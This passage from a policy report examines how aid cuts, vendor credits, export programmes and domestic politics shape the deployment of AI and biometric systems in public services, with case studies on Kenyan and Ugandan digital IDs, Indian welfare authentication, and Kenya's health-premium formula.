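Motsoeneng (2026), in *Zambia agrees health deal with US after resolving dispute*, judged Zambia's terms better than its neighbours'. Zambia may have had more bargaining power than Ghana or Zimbabwe because it is Africa's second-largest copper producer and a separate minerals deal was still to come. Other governments accepted more intrusive terms. Uganda's agreement gives American officials direct access to nine health data systems for seven years.

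The refusals suggest that poor governments do not simply take what outsiders give them. Zimbabwe's experience shows that a government that refuses can lose far more than the technology it objected to. In all three countries, though, the reported disputes were about data, specimens and control. None of the governments is known to have objected that AI was arriving before it could be supervised.

### Aid cuts and the demand for automation

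A common argument is that cuts in aid push governments towards AI while taking away the money to supervise it. A clinic that loses its donor-funded nurses has more use for software that helps the remaining staff. The same cut may remove the people who would have noticed the software's mistakes.

Kenya's framework offers some evidence of this, because under it the number of health workers was to fall while the use of software grew. The United States was to stop paying for 28,668 frontline health workers by 2028, and Kenya planned to hire 13,293, fewer than half as many. Existing staff were to take over some of the work of people who didn't fit Kenya's civil service grades. In the same period, the TaifaCare software was to spread from 2,000 facilities to 8,000. Supervising it would also have needed more people. Audits under the framework required the agreement of Kenya's data protection commissioner,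 whose office needs more resources, according to Maleche and colleagues.

These figures describe plans, and they don't show that staff losses caused the expansion of software. Kenya had adopted TaifaCare for its own reasons, and African health services were short of workers long before 2025. Aid cuts can also slow automation by forcing governments to buy other things first. After the United States began cutting aid, Zambia raised its own spending on medicines and medical supplies by 30%, and it could not spend that money on software.

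The effect on supervision is plausible but hard to demonstrate. Think Global Health warns that the new agreements' matching-fund requirements add strain where donors have already cut aid, and African governments spend only about 7% of their budgets on health on average. A health minister with a funding target to meet will probably protect spending on nurses and drugs before spending on software testers. To show this happened, researchers would need to compare ministries that lost a lot of aid with ministries that lost little, and see whether the first group bought more AI and employed fewer people to check it.

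### Free credits and tied aid

Companies have a simpler motive than donor states, since a ministry that builds its services around a product may keep paying for it. They usually offer free or discounted access at first. In February 2026 Anthropic signed a three-year agreement with Rwanda that gave government developers access to its Claude models, along with training and usage credits. In May it joined the Gates Foundation in a $200 million programme for health, education and other services. Anthropic is contributing half of that amount in credits and technical support. OpenAI and the Gates Foundation have promised $50 million in funding, technology and support to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda.

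*Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid* (George, 2026) compares such offers with aid that recipients had to spend on the donor country's goods and services. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that tying aid this way could raise a project's costs by 15–30%. At those prices, a $10 million grant buys what $7.7–8.7 million would on the open market.

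A ministry that accepts AI credits can still use another supplier, so any extra cost comes later. Suppose a ministry gets a chatbot free for two years and then pays $300,000 a year, while a rival charges $200,000 a year from the start. Over seven years, the free offer costs $1.5 million and the rival $1.4 million. The ministry could switch to the rival when the credits run out, but if retraining staff and retesting the service cost $600,000, it would pay $1.6 million in total. It therefore stays with the more expensive product. If switching cost only $200,000, the ministry could change supplier after the free years and pay $1.2 million in total, less than if it had chosen the rival from the start.

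Much of the work of switching models is supervision. A ministry that tests nothing can switch quickly, but it risks new errors. Contract terms can make leaving easier, yet the public announcement of Rwanda's agreement did not specify prices after the credits end or the government's rights on exit. The Gates Foundation appears to take the problem seriously. One of its directors said that governments' fear of depending on one company had shaped the programme with Anthropic, which plans to release its African-language datasets openly.

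Credits better explain why a government might choose one supplier over another than why it might launch early. A target such as reaching 1,000 clinics by 2028 is more likely to cause haste, because a partner that has fallen behind may want to count clinics that have the software but haven't tested it. Funders such as the World Bank, which has supported poverty scoring and lent for digital ID, face a similar temptation when they measure progress by the number of people registered.

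American government aid can favour American suppliers too. Kenya's framework included plans to use American technology to adopt good practice in digital health, and to make it easier for American investors to enter the Kenyan health market. These broad aims did not require Kenya to buy from a particular company, and Kenya itself chose TaifaCare, the main system in the plan.

### The Tony Blair Institute and Oracle

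Advice can influence a purchase earlier than credits do, because an adviser may help define the problem before a ministry looks for suppliers. The Tony Blair Institute's advice has drawn scrutiny because its donor Larry Ellison's company, Oracle, sells databases and cloud computing to governments.

In 2025 the investigative group Lighthouse Reports and the *New Statesman*, a British magazine, published an investigation based largely on interviews with current and former staff of the Institute. Some said the Institute had close ties to Oracle and had promoted Oracle's services to governments it advised. The Institute replied that it is separate from Oracle and that its policy work is independent.

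Staff accounts are useful evidence of how an organisation behaves, though former employees may have grievances and see only part of its work. They are weaker evidence of what governments did as a result. Proof that the advice caused an early or unsuitable purchase would have to come from documents on that purchase, showing what the Institute recommended, whether the ministry invited competing bids, and who set the launch date. A ministry might also have chosen Oracle without any advice, since Oracle is one of the world's largest suppliers of this kind of software.

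The conflict of interest matters even if every recommendation was sincere. A ministry with many engineers can compare an adviser's proposal with other products itself, but the hypothetical ministry would probably depend on the adviser for that comparison too.

### Export packages from the United States and China

Foreign states also promote AI as part of their rivalry with each other. President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 to spread American technology and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from US rivals. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications for uses such as health care or farming. Packages that the US government selects as priorities can receive diplomatic support and financial help, such as loans and guarantees, from its export lenders.

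A complete package suits a buyer that can't assemble the parts itself, and it might make responsibility for errors clearer than it was with the farming chatbot that Eticas reviewed. But a single faulty part is harder to replace in a complete package, and a government that borrows to buy one may still owe the money after switching it off.

China's offers often combine finance with construction by Chinese companies. At a 2024 summit with African leaders, China pledged $50 billion, according to *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships* (Munga, 2026). The pledge included a centre for cooperation on digital technology and twenty digital infrastructure projects. The United Arab Emirates has also announced a $1 billion AI initiative for Africa.

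Munga urges the United States to move faster because Kenya, Nigeria, Egypt and South Africa might otherwise settle on Chinese technology. This reason to hurry has nothing to do with whether a Kenyan ministry is ready. So far, however, it is better evidence that the United States has a motive to rush than that the pressure has affected deployment. Munga wrote in June 2026 that the United States still had no structured AI partnership with Africa, and a pledge of infrastructure doesn't show that any agency launched a system too soon. Rivalry can also help a government with two offers, because it can ask each side for a pilot, training or a later date.

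### Leaders who want the system themselves

Kenya's president, William Ruto, had his own reasons for wanting the health deal. The framework tied its data systems to the "bottom-up" economic programme he had campaigned on in 2022. Ruto's *Statement at the Signing Ceremony of the Kenya–U.S. Health Cooperation Framework* presented the deal as a step towards health insurance for all. His government negotiated the terms without publishing them, then defended the deal in court. Kenya's next general election is due in 2027, the year TaifaCare was to double its reach, though there is no evidence that the election determined the target.

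It is hard to tell why the government persisted in court, because it may have been defending the medicines more than the software. Its handling of health premiums is clearer evidence of domestic choice, since it went ahead with its scoring formula after advisers warned about it. Beraja and colleagues linked purchases of Chinese face recognition to unrest, which also suggests that some governments look for AI without much outside encouragement.

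Outsiders still bear some responsibility when the demand to deploy is domestic. A funder who knows that a minister wants a launch before an election can pay for the early date, as the foundation in the hypothetical case did, or make its money conditional on a test.

### Telling pressure from persuasion or free choice

One way to recognise pressure is by what a government would lose if it refused an AI system. If it would lose medicines that its patients already take, and not just the AI system, the offer works more like a threat. A government that has built its clinics around aid can't replace that aid within a few months, so a donor that cuts it off at short notice is using that dependence, whether or not it intends to. This is true even if, as donors can object, no country has a right to permanent aid and a demanding agreement is better than nothing.

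Persuasion works by giving a government reasons, so it should survive full disclosure. A minister who still wants a system after seeing its error rates, its third-year running costs and the adviser's donors has been persuaded. If the seller had to hide any of these to close the deal, the minister's agreement is little evidence of persuasion. Publishing the terms before signature would help outsiders judge this, and would have answered the main complaint against Kenya's government.

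A government most plausibly chose freely to deploy if it had the same plan before the outsider arrived, which successive drafts can show. In Kenya, 1,500 facilities already had TaifaCare, which suggests a domestic decision. The differences between the American template and the signed data agreement show which terms Kenya resisted. Researchers would still need Kenya's earlier rollout plan to know whether American money moved any dates earlier.

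Comparing countries could provide stronger evidence on whether outside pressure causes early deployment. If it does, governments that signed the American agreements should put AI into their clinics sooner, and with less testing, than similar governments that refused. Zimbabwe and Ghana are candidates for the second group. The comparison would need care, because Zimbabwe also lost its largest health donor, and a ministry may delay AI simply because it lacks money.

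## What digital identity projects show

Digital ID projects offer firmer evidence than the American health agreements, because two Indian states let researchers decide by lottery which areas would get fingerprint checks first. With the checks, people in Andhra Pradesh received more of the money the government owed them, but many in Jharkhand lost food they were entitled to. Uganda and Kenya have run no such experiments, but judges there have had to decide how far a government may go in making an ID compulsory.

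### How a digital ID works

To enrol someone in a digital ID system, an official records their name, date of birth and other details, and scans their fingerprints and sometimes their irises or face. Most people have to come in person and bring papers. These requirements shut out some people who live far from an office, have no papers, or have worn their fingertips smooth through manual work. In Kenya, people from border regions struggle to register because officials suspect them of being foreigners, according to ResilientAfrica Network's *Understanding Socio-economic Benefits, Costs and Challenges of Digital Identity Systems* (2019), a USAID-funded study of Uganda, Kenya and Tanzania.

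The system then compares the new fingerprints with everyone else's to find duplicates. A false match makes a genuine applicant look like someone trying to enrol twice, and she gets no number unless an official reviews her case. False matches become more likely as the register grows.

Before a person can use the ID to claim a benefit, somebody has to link its number to that person's entry on the list of recipients. Governments may delete unlinked entries, assuming they are "ghosts", invented recipients whose money an official collects. *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) discusses an official claim that India saved $2.1 billion in food subsidies by removing 23 million duplicates. Nobody had matched the deletions to real households, so the claimed savings may include benefits withheld from real recipients, such as a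 widow who missed the deadline to link her ID.

The last step, authentication, happens each time someone collects a benefit. In Andhra Pradesh, the recipient put a card into a small machine and scanned a randomly chosen finger. If the scan matched the print stored on the card, the machine authorised the payment and printed a receipt. Aadhaar, India's national ID, often checks the print against a central database instead, so it also needs a working connection. In Rajasthan, fewer than a quarter of recipients passed an Aadhaar check on the first attempt, though about 96% passed within four attempts.

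### When 2% of checks fail

Suppose a country checks the identity of 10 million people a month as they collect a benefit, and 2% still fail after all retries. If they have no other way to prove who they are, 200,000 people go without the benefit that month. At Rajasthan's failure rate after four attempts, about 400,000 would.

The same failure rate can cause very different harm. If a ministry makes monthly payments to 10 million people with a 98% success rate, 200,000 payments fail each month, or 2.4 million a year. If the same 200,000 people are rejected every month, because of worn fingerprints or a misspelt name, they get nothing all year and nobody else notices a problem. If the failures are random, because the network goes down, about 2.15 million people miss at least one payment. Repeated failures do more harm to each person but are easier to fix, since an official could list the people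 affected and pay them another way.

A paper procedure that served nine in ten of the genuine claimants who failed the identity check would cut the number turned away each month from about 200,000 to about 20,000, but it would also let in some impostors. If one claimant in 1,000 is an impostor, a check that catches all of them stops 10,000 false claims a month and turns away about 200,000 genuine ones. If one in 20 is an impostor, it stops 500,000 false claims. A government therefore needs to know how much identity fraud it has before it makes the check compulsory, and few governments have this information.

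### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

India guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year. In Andhra Pradesh, workers used to collect their wages at a post office, and many left their passbooks with a local official who collected for them. An official could report that a worker had earned 150 rupees when she had earned 100, pay her 90, and keep the other 60.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, tested whether biometric smartcards would reduce this theft in the work scheme and in pensions for widows, elderly people and disabled people. Their experiment covered eight districts with a rural population of about 19 million. A lottery assigned 112 subdistricts to get the cards first and 45 to get them last, with 139 in between as a buffer. After two years, the researchers compared the first group with the last, using official payment records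 and interviews with 8,114 households. They needed both sources to identify money that the government recorded as paid but households never received.

Workers in the smartcard areas spent 22 minutes less collecting each payment, which otherwise took nearly two hours. They were also paid six to ten days sooner than the usual 34-day wait. Their weekly earnings from the scheme rose by 24%, although the government spent no more. The estimated share of wage money lost before it reached workers fell from 30.7% to 18%. These two percentages are rough because the researchers had to correct for households that held several job cards, as many did. The rise in earnings is more reliable. The bank commission for the work scheme came to about $4 million a year in these districts, less than the value of the time workers saved.

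The researchers found no sign that poorer recipients lost out, and 90% of workers and 93% of pensioners preferred the new system. Still, about 60% of workers were afraid that the machine would fail when they went to collect their pay.

Besides introducing the fingerprint check, the state moved payments from the post office and village officials to banks, whose contractors hired women living in the villages to hand out the cash. In villages that had switched, people without a card got their money just as quickly as people with one, so payments probably sped up because of the move to banks and their contractors. Theft fell only among people with cards, which suggests that the fingerprint check reduced it. The lottery did not decide who got a card within a village, so these comparisons between people with and without cards are less reliable than the main results.

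The experiment also tested a system with several years of practice behind it, not a rushed launch. The smartcard project had started in 2006, but by late 2009 the banks in these eight districts had made very little progress. The state gave their contracts to banks that had already solved the main problems elsewhere. This sequence is close to what Doumba recommends when he asks governments to run pilots first.

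The state nearly scrapped the cards in 2013 anyway. Local officials, who were losing money they used to steal, passed on complaints about the system far more often than praise, and political leaders began to doubt it. The survey results helped persuade the leaders to keep the cards. A government that can't measure how a system performs may drop a good one or keep a bad one.

### Aadhaar checks in Jharkhand

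Jharkhand, a poorer state in eastern India, has a programme through which about 15 million people receive subsidised food, which families buy each month from a licensed dealer. The state began requiring an Aadhaar fingerprint check at the shop, and researchers randomised the order in which areas introduced it. The check by itself did not reduce theft. It slightly raised the average family's cost of collecting food, and families that had not already linked an Aadhaar number received about 10% less.

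In 2017 the state also used the machines' records to calculate how much grain each dealer should still have in stock, and sent that much less. Theft fell, but so did the amount of food that families received. Many dealers had probably sold the missing grain already and passed the shortage on to their customers. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports that between 1.5 and 2 million genuine recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

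Drèze and several co-authors argue in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that the researchers' public summaries of these findings were misleading. They call the result "pain without gain" and say that the short-lived attempt to adjust dealers' stocks doesn't change that verdict. Muralidharan and colleagues defend their reading. The two sides disagree mostly about how much credit the later fall in theft deserves, and both report harm to genuine recipients.

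An earlier survey by Drèze and others, of 890 households at 32 ration shops in Jharkhand, gives some idea of who was at risk. About 7% of the households had no member with an Aadhaar number, and these were mainly elderly couples or widows living alone. Families whose shop used online checks made 1.5 trips a month to get their food, compared with 1.1 where the checks worked offline, though the survey doesn't report whether chance could explain the gap.

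### Why similar technology had different effects

| | Andhra Pradesh | Jharkhand |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Wages and pensions | Subsidised food |
| Who handed it over | New staff hired through banks | The same dealers as before |
| If the fingerprint check was impossible | Payment by hand against a list of names | A code sent to a phone, which few recipients could use |
| What the state's money rewarded | Payments delivered, through a 2% commission | Low recorded stocks, once the state began deducting unsold grain |
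| Theft | Fell | Did not fall until the state cut dealers' supplies |
| Genuine recipients | Received more, sooner | Some lost part or all of their food |

The fallback made the clearest difference. In Andhra Pradesh, a worker without a card could still collect her wages by signing or giving a thumbprint on paper. Jharkhand officially had a fallback too, but it required a phone number correctly linked to the recipient's Aadhaar record. Andhra Pradesh accepted some fraud in order to keep paying real people. About 11% of the households sampled from the work scheme's records were ghosts, and the cards did not significantly reduce that share, because the state kept allowing payments without a fingerprint.

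Incentives added to the difference between the two states. Banks in Andhra Pradesh earned their commission only when money reached someone, so they lost income if they turned a worker away. A ration dealer in Jharkhand lost nothing when a customer's fingerprint check failed, and could hope to sell that customer's grain elsewhere.

The two states also had different kinds of theft. A fingerprint scan can confirm that a recipient exists and has come to collect, which makes it harder for an official to invent her or claim in her name. But it can't show how much she took home, so a dealer can record five kilos of rice and hand her four. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that authentication also can't fix a faulty proxy means test, which determines who is poor enough to qualify.

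The comparison can't control for Andhra Pradesh's better governance. Its senior officials gave the project money and attention, and the state was already among the best at running the work scheme. That fits the view that weak capacity causes the harm. But almost any government could provide a printed list of names and an ink pad, and these would have protected many of the people Jharkhand turned away.

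Across India as a whole, Aadhaar is one obstacle among many. In a 2019 national survey, 1.5% of respondents blamed Aadhaar for being shut out of food rations, while 3.2% blamed something else. For the work scheme, 1% blamed Aadhaar and 31% blamed something else. These figures support the argument that critics compare new systems with an ideal past. But if the 1.5% applied to the 330 million people who regularly used Aadhaar for rations, about 5 million people would be affected. Homeless people were disproportionately affected.

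India designed Aadhaar itself, so neither experiment says much about outside pressure.

### Uganda's national ID

Uganda launched its national ID card project in 2014. ResilientAfrica Network, based at Makerere University in Kampala, estimated that the rollout of the card, popularly called Ndaga Muntu, cost $56.2 million, or about $4 per ID. Only 2% of that went on printing cards and everything that followed enrolment.

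The ID did bring benefits. The government reported saving $10 million in the first year it used the ID to check the public payroll, and an official said some people had been drawing four salaries. If those savings were genuine and continued, they would pay for the rollout in under six years. India's experience is a reason to ask, though, whether any of the names removed belonged to real employees. Ugandans could also travel to Kenya on the card instead of paying for a temporary document. In a household survey, 95% of people said getting the card had cost them no more than 5,000 shillings, about $1.40.

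If the machines could not read someone's fingerprints, officials sent that person to the capital to register again. This cost 50,000 shillings (about $14), twice the state's monthly old-age grant of 25,000 shillings. Manual labourers are more likely than office workers to have worn fingerprints, so the poorest people were also the most likely to face this cost.

The harm grew because the government had made the card compulsory. Daily Monitor's *CSOs petition court to nullify IDs for elderly* describes a legal challenge to sections of a 2015 law that, the claimants said, made the ID the only identification accepted for the old-age grant. Privacy International's *ISER & Others v Attorney General of Uganda & Another* cites a 2021 report by New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice and two Ugandan groups, which estimated that up to a third of adults had not received a card.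 Making welfare depend on such an incomplete register is a clear example of premature load bearing. OpenGlobalRights' *Human rights gateway or gatekeeper* reports that thousands of older people lost the grant and that health centres "chased away" women and children without cards.

In April 2022, three Ugandan organisations sued to make the government accept other identification for essential services, but did not ask the court to abolish the national ID (Unwanted Witness, *Civil Society sues Government over Ndaga Muntu National ID*, 2022). The New York University centre submitted a brief arguing that the government must justify any measure that excludes people (Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, *Technology & Human Rights*). The judge admitted the brief over the government's objections.

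In June 2025 the High Court left the rules as they were. According to *The Ghost in the Machine*, an advocacy group's case study, the court reasoned that Ndaga Muntu was not a "digital ID system" because it worked mainly offline. That distinction seems irrelevant to a pensioner without a card, who loses her grant whether the system works online or offline.

Uganda has since registered many more people. Musoke's *Gaps in Uganda's digital ID rollout could exclude people with disabilities* reports that in February 2026 the registration authority declared a nationwide drive complete, with more than 35 million people identified and nearly 90% of its renewal target met. But being registered does not mean having a card. While the drive was still under way, *The Ghost in the Machine* reported that it had registered about 13 million people and that about 1.7 million cards had been printed. Printing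 picked up later, but those figures show how a country can be close to full enrolment and still have people arrive at a clinic without a card. The government used voter location slips as a substitute for the 2026 elections, and could presumably accept a substitute at clinics too.

Outsiders probably didn't push Uganda into this. The 2021 report blamed the government's own "national security approach", though the report also questioned the motives of the project's funders, according to Biometric Update's *Ugandan ID system a national security weapon that denies human rights*. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, backed the report and also paid for much of the favourable study in Andhra Pradesh, so a funder's preferences can't easily explain why the two reached such different conclusions.

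### Kenya's Huduma Namba and its successor

Kenyans have reason to be wary of compulsory identification. From 1915 the colonial government made African men register and carry their papers in a metal container around the neck. In 2019 Kenya's government required people to register for Huduma Namba, a new system that would give each person one number for all public services. The law allowed the government to collect DNA and the coordinates of people's homes.

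In January 2020 the High Court halted Huduma Namba, Kenya's digital identity scheme, until the country had proper data protection rules. The government began issuing cards anyway. In October 2021 the court ruled that this was unlawful because officials had not first assessed the risks to people's data, as a 2019 Act required. In 2023 a new government replaced Huduma Namba with Maisha Namba, a number meant to last from birth to death. Judges suspended that scheme more than once, but the High Court let it resume in August 2024.

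Kenya's judges stopped a compulsory ID before most services depended on it, while Uganda's judges ruled years after clinics and grant offices had begun turning people away. The difference supports the view that accountability matters, although Kenya's courts objected mainly to how the government handled data and did not require it to show that nobody would lose a service.

According to a later summary of the three-country study by ResilientAfrica Network, Huduma Namba "dramatically improved" services. That is hard to reconcile with the litigation that lasted for much of the scheme's short existence. Kenya's older national ID, which dates from 1995, provides better evidence, and it causes some harm without any technical failure. One Kenyan who had applied for an IT job far from home told the researchers that the employer wanted only local people and could tell from the ID card where the applicant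 came from.

### World Bank lending for identity systems

The World Bank estimates that about a billion people have no official proof of identity, and it lends to governments that want to register them. In 2020 it approved $115 million for Nigeria's national ID, alongside $315 million from European lenders, and in 2023 it approved $350 million for Ethiopia's. The Nigerian project mainly aims to increase the number of people with an ID number. Counting the numbers issued will show whether the project achieved that, but it won't identify people whom a clinic turned away because they didn't have an ID number.

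A 2021 report by the New York University centre and its Ugandan partners called on the Bank, UN agencies and donors to urge Uganda to prevent further "wholesale exclusion", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uganda*. A year later the centre criticised the Bank itself, arguing that it had helped to spread a model based on Aadhaar, which treats identification mainly as a way into payments and markets and neglects people's legal status.

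The Bank bases its published position on ten principles for identification systems, which it championed before that criticism appeared. They call for universal coverage and accessibility, secure design, and protection of users' privacy and rights. The principles themselves give the two sides little to disagree about, but a government can endorse universal coverage as a goal and still cut people off before reaching it, as Uganda did. A lender committed to universal coverage could withhold part of its money until the borrower accepted other proof of identity, or until an independent survey showed that nearly everyone had a card.

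### What carries over to AI

Biometric matching is a form of AI, so these projects are direct evidence about one kind of government AI. But much of the harm had other causes. A more accurate fingerprint reader would not have helped Ugandans who had no card, Kenyans whom officials took for foreigners, or families whose ration dealer had sold their grain. Those people suffered because governments made one document the only way to get a service, which could also happen with a paper card.

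The same danger exists wherever a government makes an AI system the only way to get a benefit. Even a small error rate affects large numbers of people. Staff respond to what their employer pays them for, and official records leave out people who left without the benefit. Experience in Andhra Pradesh suggests that a working alternative for people the system fails can matter more than the system's accuracy.

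The smartcards' success does not carry over as easily to formulas that estimate incomes and rank families. A fingerprint check tests whether the woman at the counter is the person on the list, and a clerk who has known her for twenty years can see at once when the machine is wrong. He has no such way to tell whether a formula has overestimated her income or wrongly ranked her below a family on the other side of the district.

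## What automated welfare decisions show

Kenya's public health insurer uses a proxy means test to decide what families without payslips must pay, and Jordan uses one to choose which families receive cash. Critics in both countries say these formulas make poor families look richer than they are. In Kenya, reporters obtained enough of the design to rebuild the formula and check this claim. The most favourable evidence comes from Togo, where the government used phone records to identify poor people, and from Indonesia, where researchers tested a formula against villagers' judgement.

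### From survey to score

A proxy means test begins with a household survey. Interviewers ask thousands of families what they consume and record traits that are easier to check, such as family size and wall material. Statisticians then fit a linear regression, which weights the traits so that its predictions of consumption are as close as possible to the survey figures overall. To score a new family, the agency adds up the weights of its traits.

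Most of these formulas predict consumption, because people with irregular earnings can report what they spend more reliably than what they earn. The formulas usually predict the logarithm of consumption, so each weight changes the estimate by a fixed percentage. If owning a radio had a weight of 0.10, it would raise a family's estimated consumption by about 10.5%.

Margaret Grosh, an economist at the World Bank, helped formalise the method in the mid-1990s to decide who qualified for help in countries where few people had tax records, according to Lighthouse Reports. Supporters call it imperfect but practical. A report for Australia's aid agency found that versions in four countries missed between 44% and 71% of poor households.

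### Why linear regression overestimates the poor

Two families with the same roof, radio and schooling get the same score, even if one has just lost its main wage, because the formula gives both the average for families like them. That average is too high for the poorest families, who tend to be doing worse than their belongings suggest, and too low for the richest, who tend to be doing better.

The size of the error depends on R², the share of the variation in log income that the formula explains. Least squares, the usual fitting method, leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the predictions. The covariance between predicted and true log income therefore equals the variance of the predictions, which is R² times the variance of true log income. Dividing that covariance by the variance of true log income gives the slope of predictions against the truth, which is R². So, on average:

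predicted gap from the mean = R² × true gap from the mean

Lighthouse Reports put the formula's R² at 0.46 for rural Kenya. If log income has a standard deviation of 0.6, a household 1.5 standard deviations below the mean has a log income 0.9 below it. The formula predicts a gap of only 0.46 × 0.9, or 0.414. It therefore overestimates the household's log income by 0.486, and its income by about 63%, since e^0.486 is about 1.63.

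Kenya charges 2.75% of estimated income. If the household really earns KSh 12,000 a month (roughly $90), the same assumptions give these results:

| Household | True monthly income | Typical estimate | Correct premium | Premium charged | Share of true income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 deviations below the mean | KSh 12,000 | KSh 19,500 | KSh 330 | KSh 537 | 4.5% |
| At the mean | KSh 29,500 | KSh 29,500 | KSh 812 | KSh 812 | 2.75% |
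| 1.5 deviations above the mean | KSh 72,600 | KSh 44,700 | KSh 1,996 | KSh 1,228 | 1.7% |

A levy meant to take the same share of income from everyone therefore takes a larger share from the poor. A better formula reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. At the R² of 0.66 that Lighthouse Reports found for urban Kenya, the formula would overestimate the poor household's income by about 36% and set its premium at about KSh 448.

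Shrinking every gap by the same proportion matters less when a government uses the score only to rank families, because the order stays the same. A programme that pays the lowest-scoring 40% of families is harmed only by the formula's other errors, which put some families in the wrong order. Kenya uses the score to calculate each family's bill, so both problems harm families there.

Kenya could stretch the predictions by dividing each predicted gap by 0.46. That would remove the average overcharge but more than double the scatter around the average, and some poor families with electricity and a radio would get much larger bills. Statisticians can also fit the formula to give more weight to poor families. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle tried this in *A Poor Means Test?* (2018) with data from nine African countries and usually got better results. Even so, paying everyone the same amount,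 or choosing families by simple facts such as their size and their members' ages, reduced poverty about as well.

### How Kenya came to bill by formula

Only about 17% of Kenyan workers have formal jobs with payslips. Everyone else could voluntarily join the old insurer, the National Hospital Insurance Fund, for KSh 500 a month. Audi-Poquillon, who interviewed 48 people involved in the health reforms, writes in *Kenya's President Rushed Through Universal Health Reforms* (allAfrica, 2026) that only about a quarter of Kenyans had any health cover by 2023.

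President Ruto replaced the fund with the Social Health Authority, which every Kenyan must join. Audi-Poquillon found that Ruto's office ran the reform, bypassing the health ministry and the old insurer, and that parliament had three days to examine the law instead of the usual 14. In July 2024 the High Court struck down parts of the law because the public had not been consulted enough. An appeal court suspended that ruling in September, and the scheme started in October.

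The formula had an equally tight schedule. The government published its general form in March 2024, without saying which household traits it would use. Brian Lishenga, who chairs an association of private hospitals, said it "could as well have been written in ancient Egyptian". On 1 May Palladium, a consultancy, advertised for a consultant to find the traits that best predicted income (*Consultancy with PROPEL Health Kenya*, 2024). The job was 30 days' work, due by 1 July, and the United States paid for the project through USAID. The advertisement shows how little time the designers expected to have, though not whether the authority used the consultant's results.

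PROPEL Health's own account of the project describes gathering evidence for the new insurance regulations and working with the president's office on the cost of services, but doesn't mention the means test. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked for Palladium in 2023, said the designers could try to classify poor households correctly and undercharge some rich ones, or classify rich households correctly and overcharge more of the poor. He said the government chose the second.

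Khaoya defended that choice by arguing that a rich person whose bill is too low will never report the mistake, while a poor person whose bill is too high can appeal. This makes sense for collecting revenue, but it relies on the people with the least time and money to correct the government's errors. Linear regression overestimates the poorest whatever its designers intend, so it is hard to know how much the choice added to the problem.

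### What the reconstruction found

In August 2025 Africa Uncensored, a Kenyan investigative newsroom, asked the authority for the exact formula, its variables and their weights. The authority did not respond until Kenya's ombudsman ordered it to. In November it released the list of 43 variables, the general formula and the name of the survey behind it, but not the weights.

That was enough to build an approximate copy. The newsroom worked with Lighthouse Reports and *The Guardian*. The results appeared in May 2026 in Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues' *Hiding Behind AI* (2026) and Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026). The team obtained the government's 2021 survey of about 17,000 households and split it into urban and rural parts. They fitted the regression to 80% of the households in each part, then compared its predictions for the remaining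 20% with those households' actual consumption.

The reconstructed formula overestimated the consumption of 80% of the poorest households and got only 16% right. It underestimated the consumption of more than 60% of the wealthiest. It wrongly placed 39% of the poorest 40% of households above that group, a mistake known as exclusion error. For the poorest quarter, the exclusion error was more than half. Choosing 40% of households by lottery would miss 60% of the poorest 40%, so the formula does better than chance, but it is not accurate enough to set a fair bill for each family.

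The survey includes an elderly farmer and his wife in Murang'a County who drink rainwater and sometimes skip meals. The formula would charge them more than 2.5 times what they should pay, partly because they have a covered toilet and a radio and he completed a year of vocational school. Poor families with electricity, a secondary education or a home in a richer county were also more likely than other poor families to be misclassified. Those traits usually go with higher incomes, so the formula works worst for people who have them but are still poor.

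Academics at three universities reviewed the reconstruction, but the authority may have cleaned the data or adjusted the results in ways it didn't disclose. The test used answers given to trained interviewers, while real applicants fill in a form themselves, sometimes with a volunteer's help, and may understate what they own. The team also didn't compare the formula with other ways of setting premiums, so it can't say whether another would have done better.

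*Social protection in Kenya* (Ng'ang'a and Khaoya, 2025) gives a more favourable estimate for a proxy means test designed for the health ministry using a different kind of regression. Its abstract reports an exclusion error of 25.9% at the 40th percentile, well below 39%. For the poorest quarter, it reports 2.7%, while Lighthouse Reports found more than half. That gap is so wide that the two teams may have defined the error differently. The paper was withdrawn at its authors' request in May 2026, the month the investigation came out, and the notice gives no reason. The paper is therefore weak evidence for the government's formula.

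### Warnings before the launch

The authority had hired a consultancy, IDinsight, to evaluate the formula before the scheme opened. In its report, which the journalists obtained, IDinsight called the formula "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey had too few households from very poor areas and predated several economic shocks. IDinsight wrote that without new data, the system was "highly likely to miscalculate" what people should pay.

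No new national survey was available, so IDinsight suggested repairs to the model. A first model would sort households into low, middle and high incomes, and separate models would then place them in narrower bands. Fixed rules would move some families down automatically, such as those headed by a retired person. IDinsight delivered its final report in late September 2024, days before the launch. It estimated a 7% improvement in predictions for low-income households but did not guarantee that the whole model would improve.

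IDinsight's later public account, *Improving equity in AI for estimating household incomes*, is much more positive. It doesn't name the country, but the details match Kenya. It describes a three-week survey of more than 2,000 households in poor areas of 20 counties, and reports that the new model, with automatic corrections and appeals, put low-income households in the right income group 95% of the time. But every household in that test had a low income, so a model that labelled every household in the country "low-income" would have scored 100%.

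Lighthouse Reports rebuilt the proposed repairs, tested them on the 2021 survey, and found that the repairs made the results worse. The original formula put 54% of low-income households in the correct band, and the repaired version put 47% there. This test was harder than IDinsight's because it required the formula to place households in the correct narrow band and did not count corrections made on appeal. The authority may never have used the repairs. When it answered the ombudsman's order more than a year later, it described the original formula.

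Other warnings are less well documented. The Elephant, a Kenyan publication that carried the investigation, cites a source who said the World Bank and the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, had both cautioned that the formula would handle Kenyans' irregular earnings poorly. A former UN employee said the organisation had advised against deploying the system as it stood. Another source described resistance inside the health ministry and pressure from "a very high place". These accounts are mostly anonymous, but they are consistent with what Audi-Poquillon found about the president's role.

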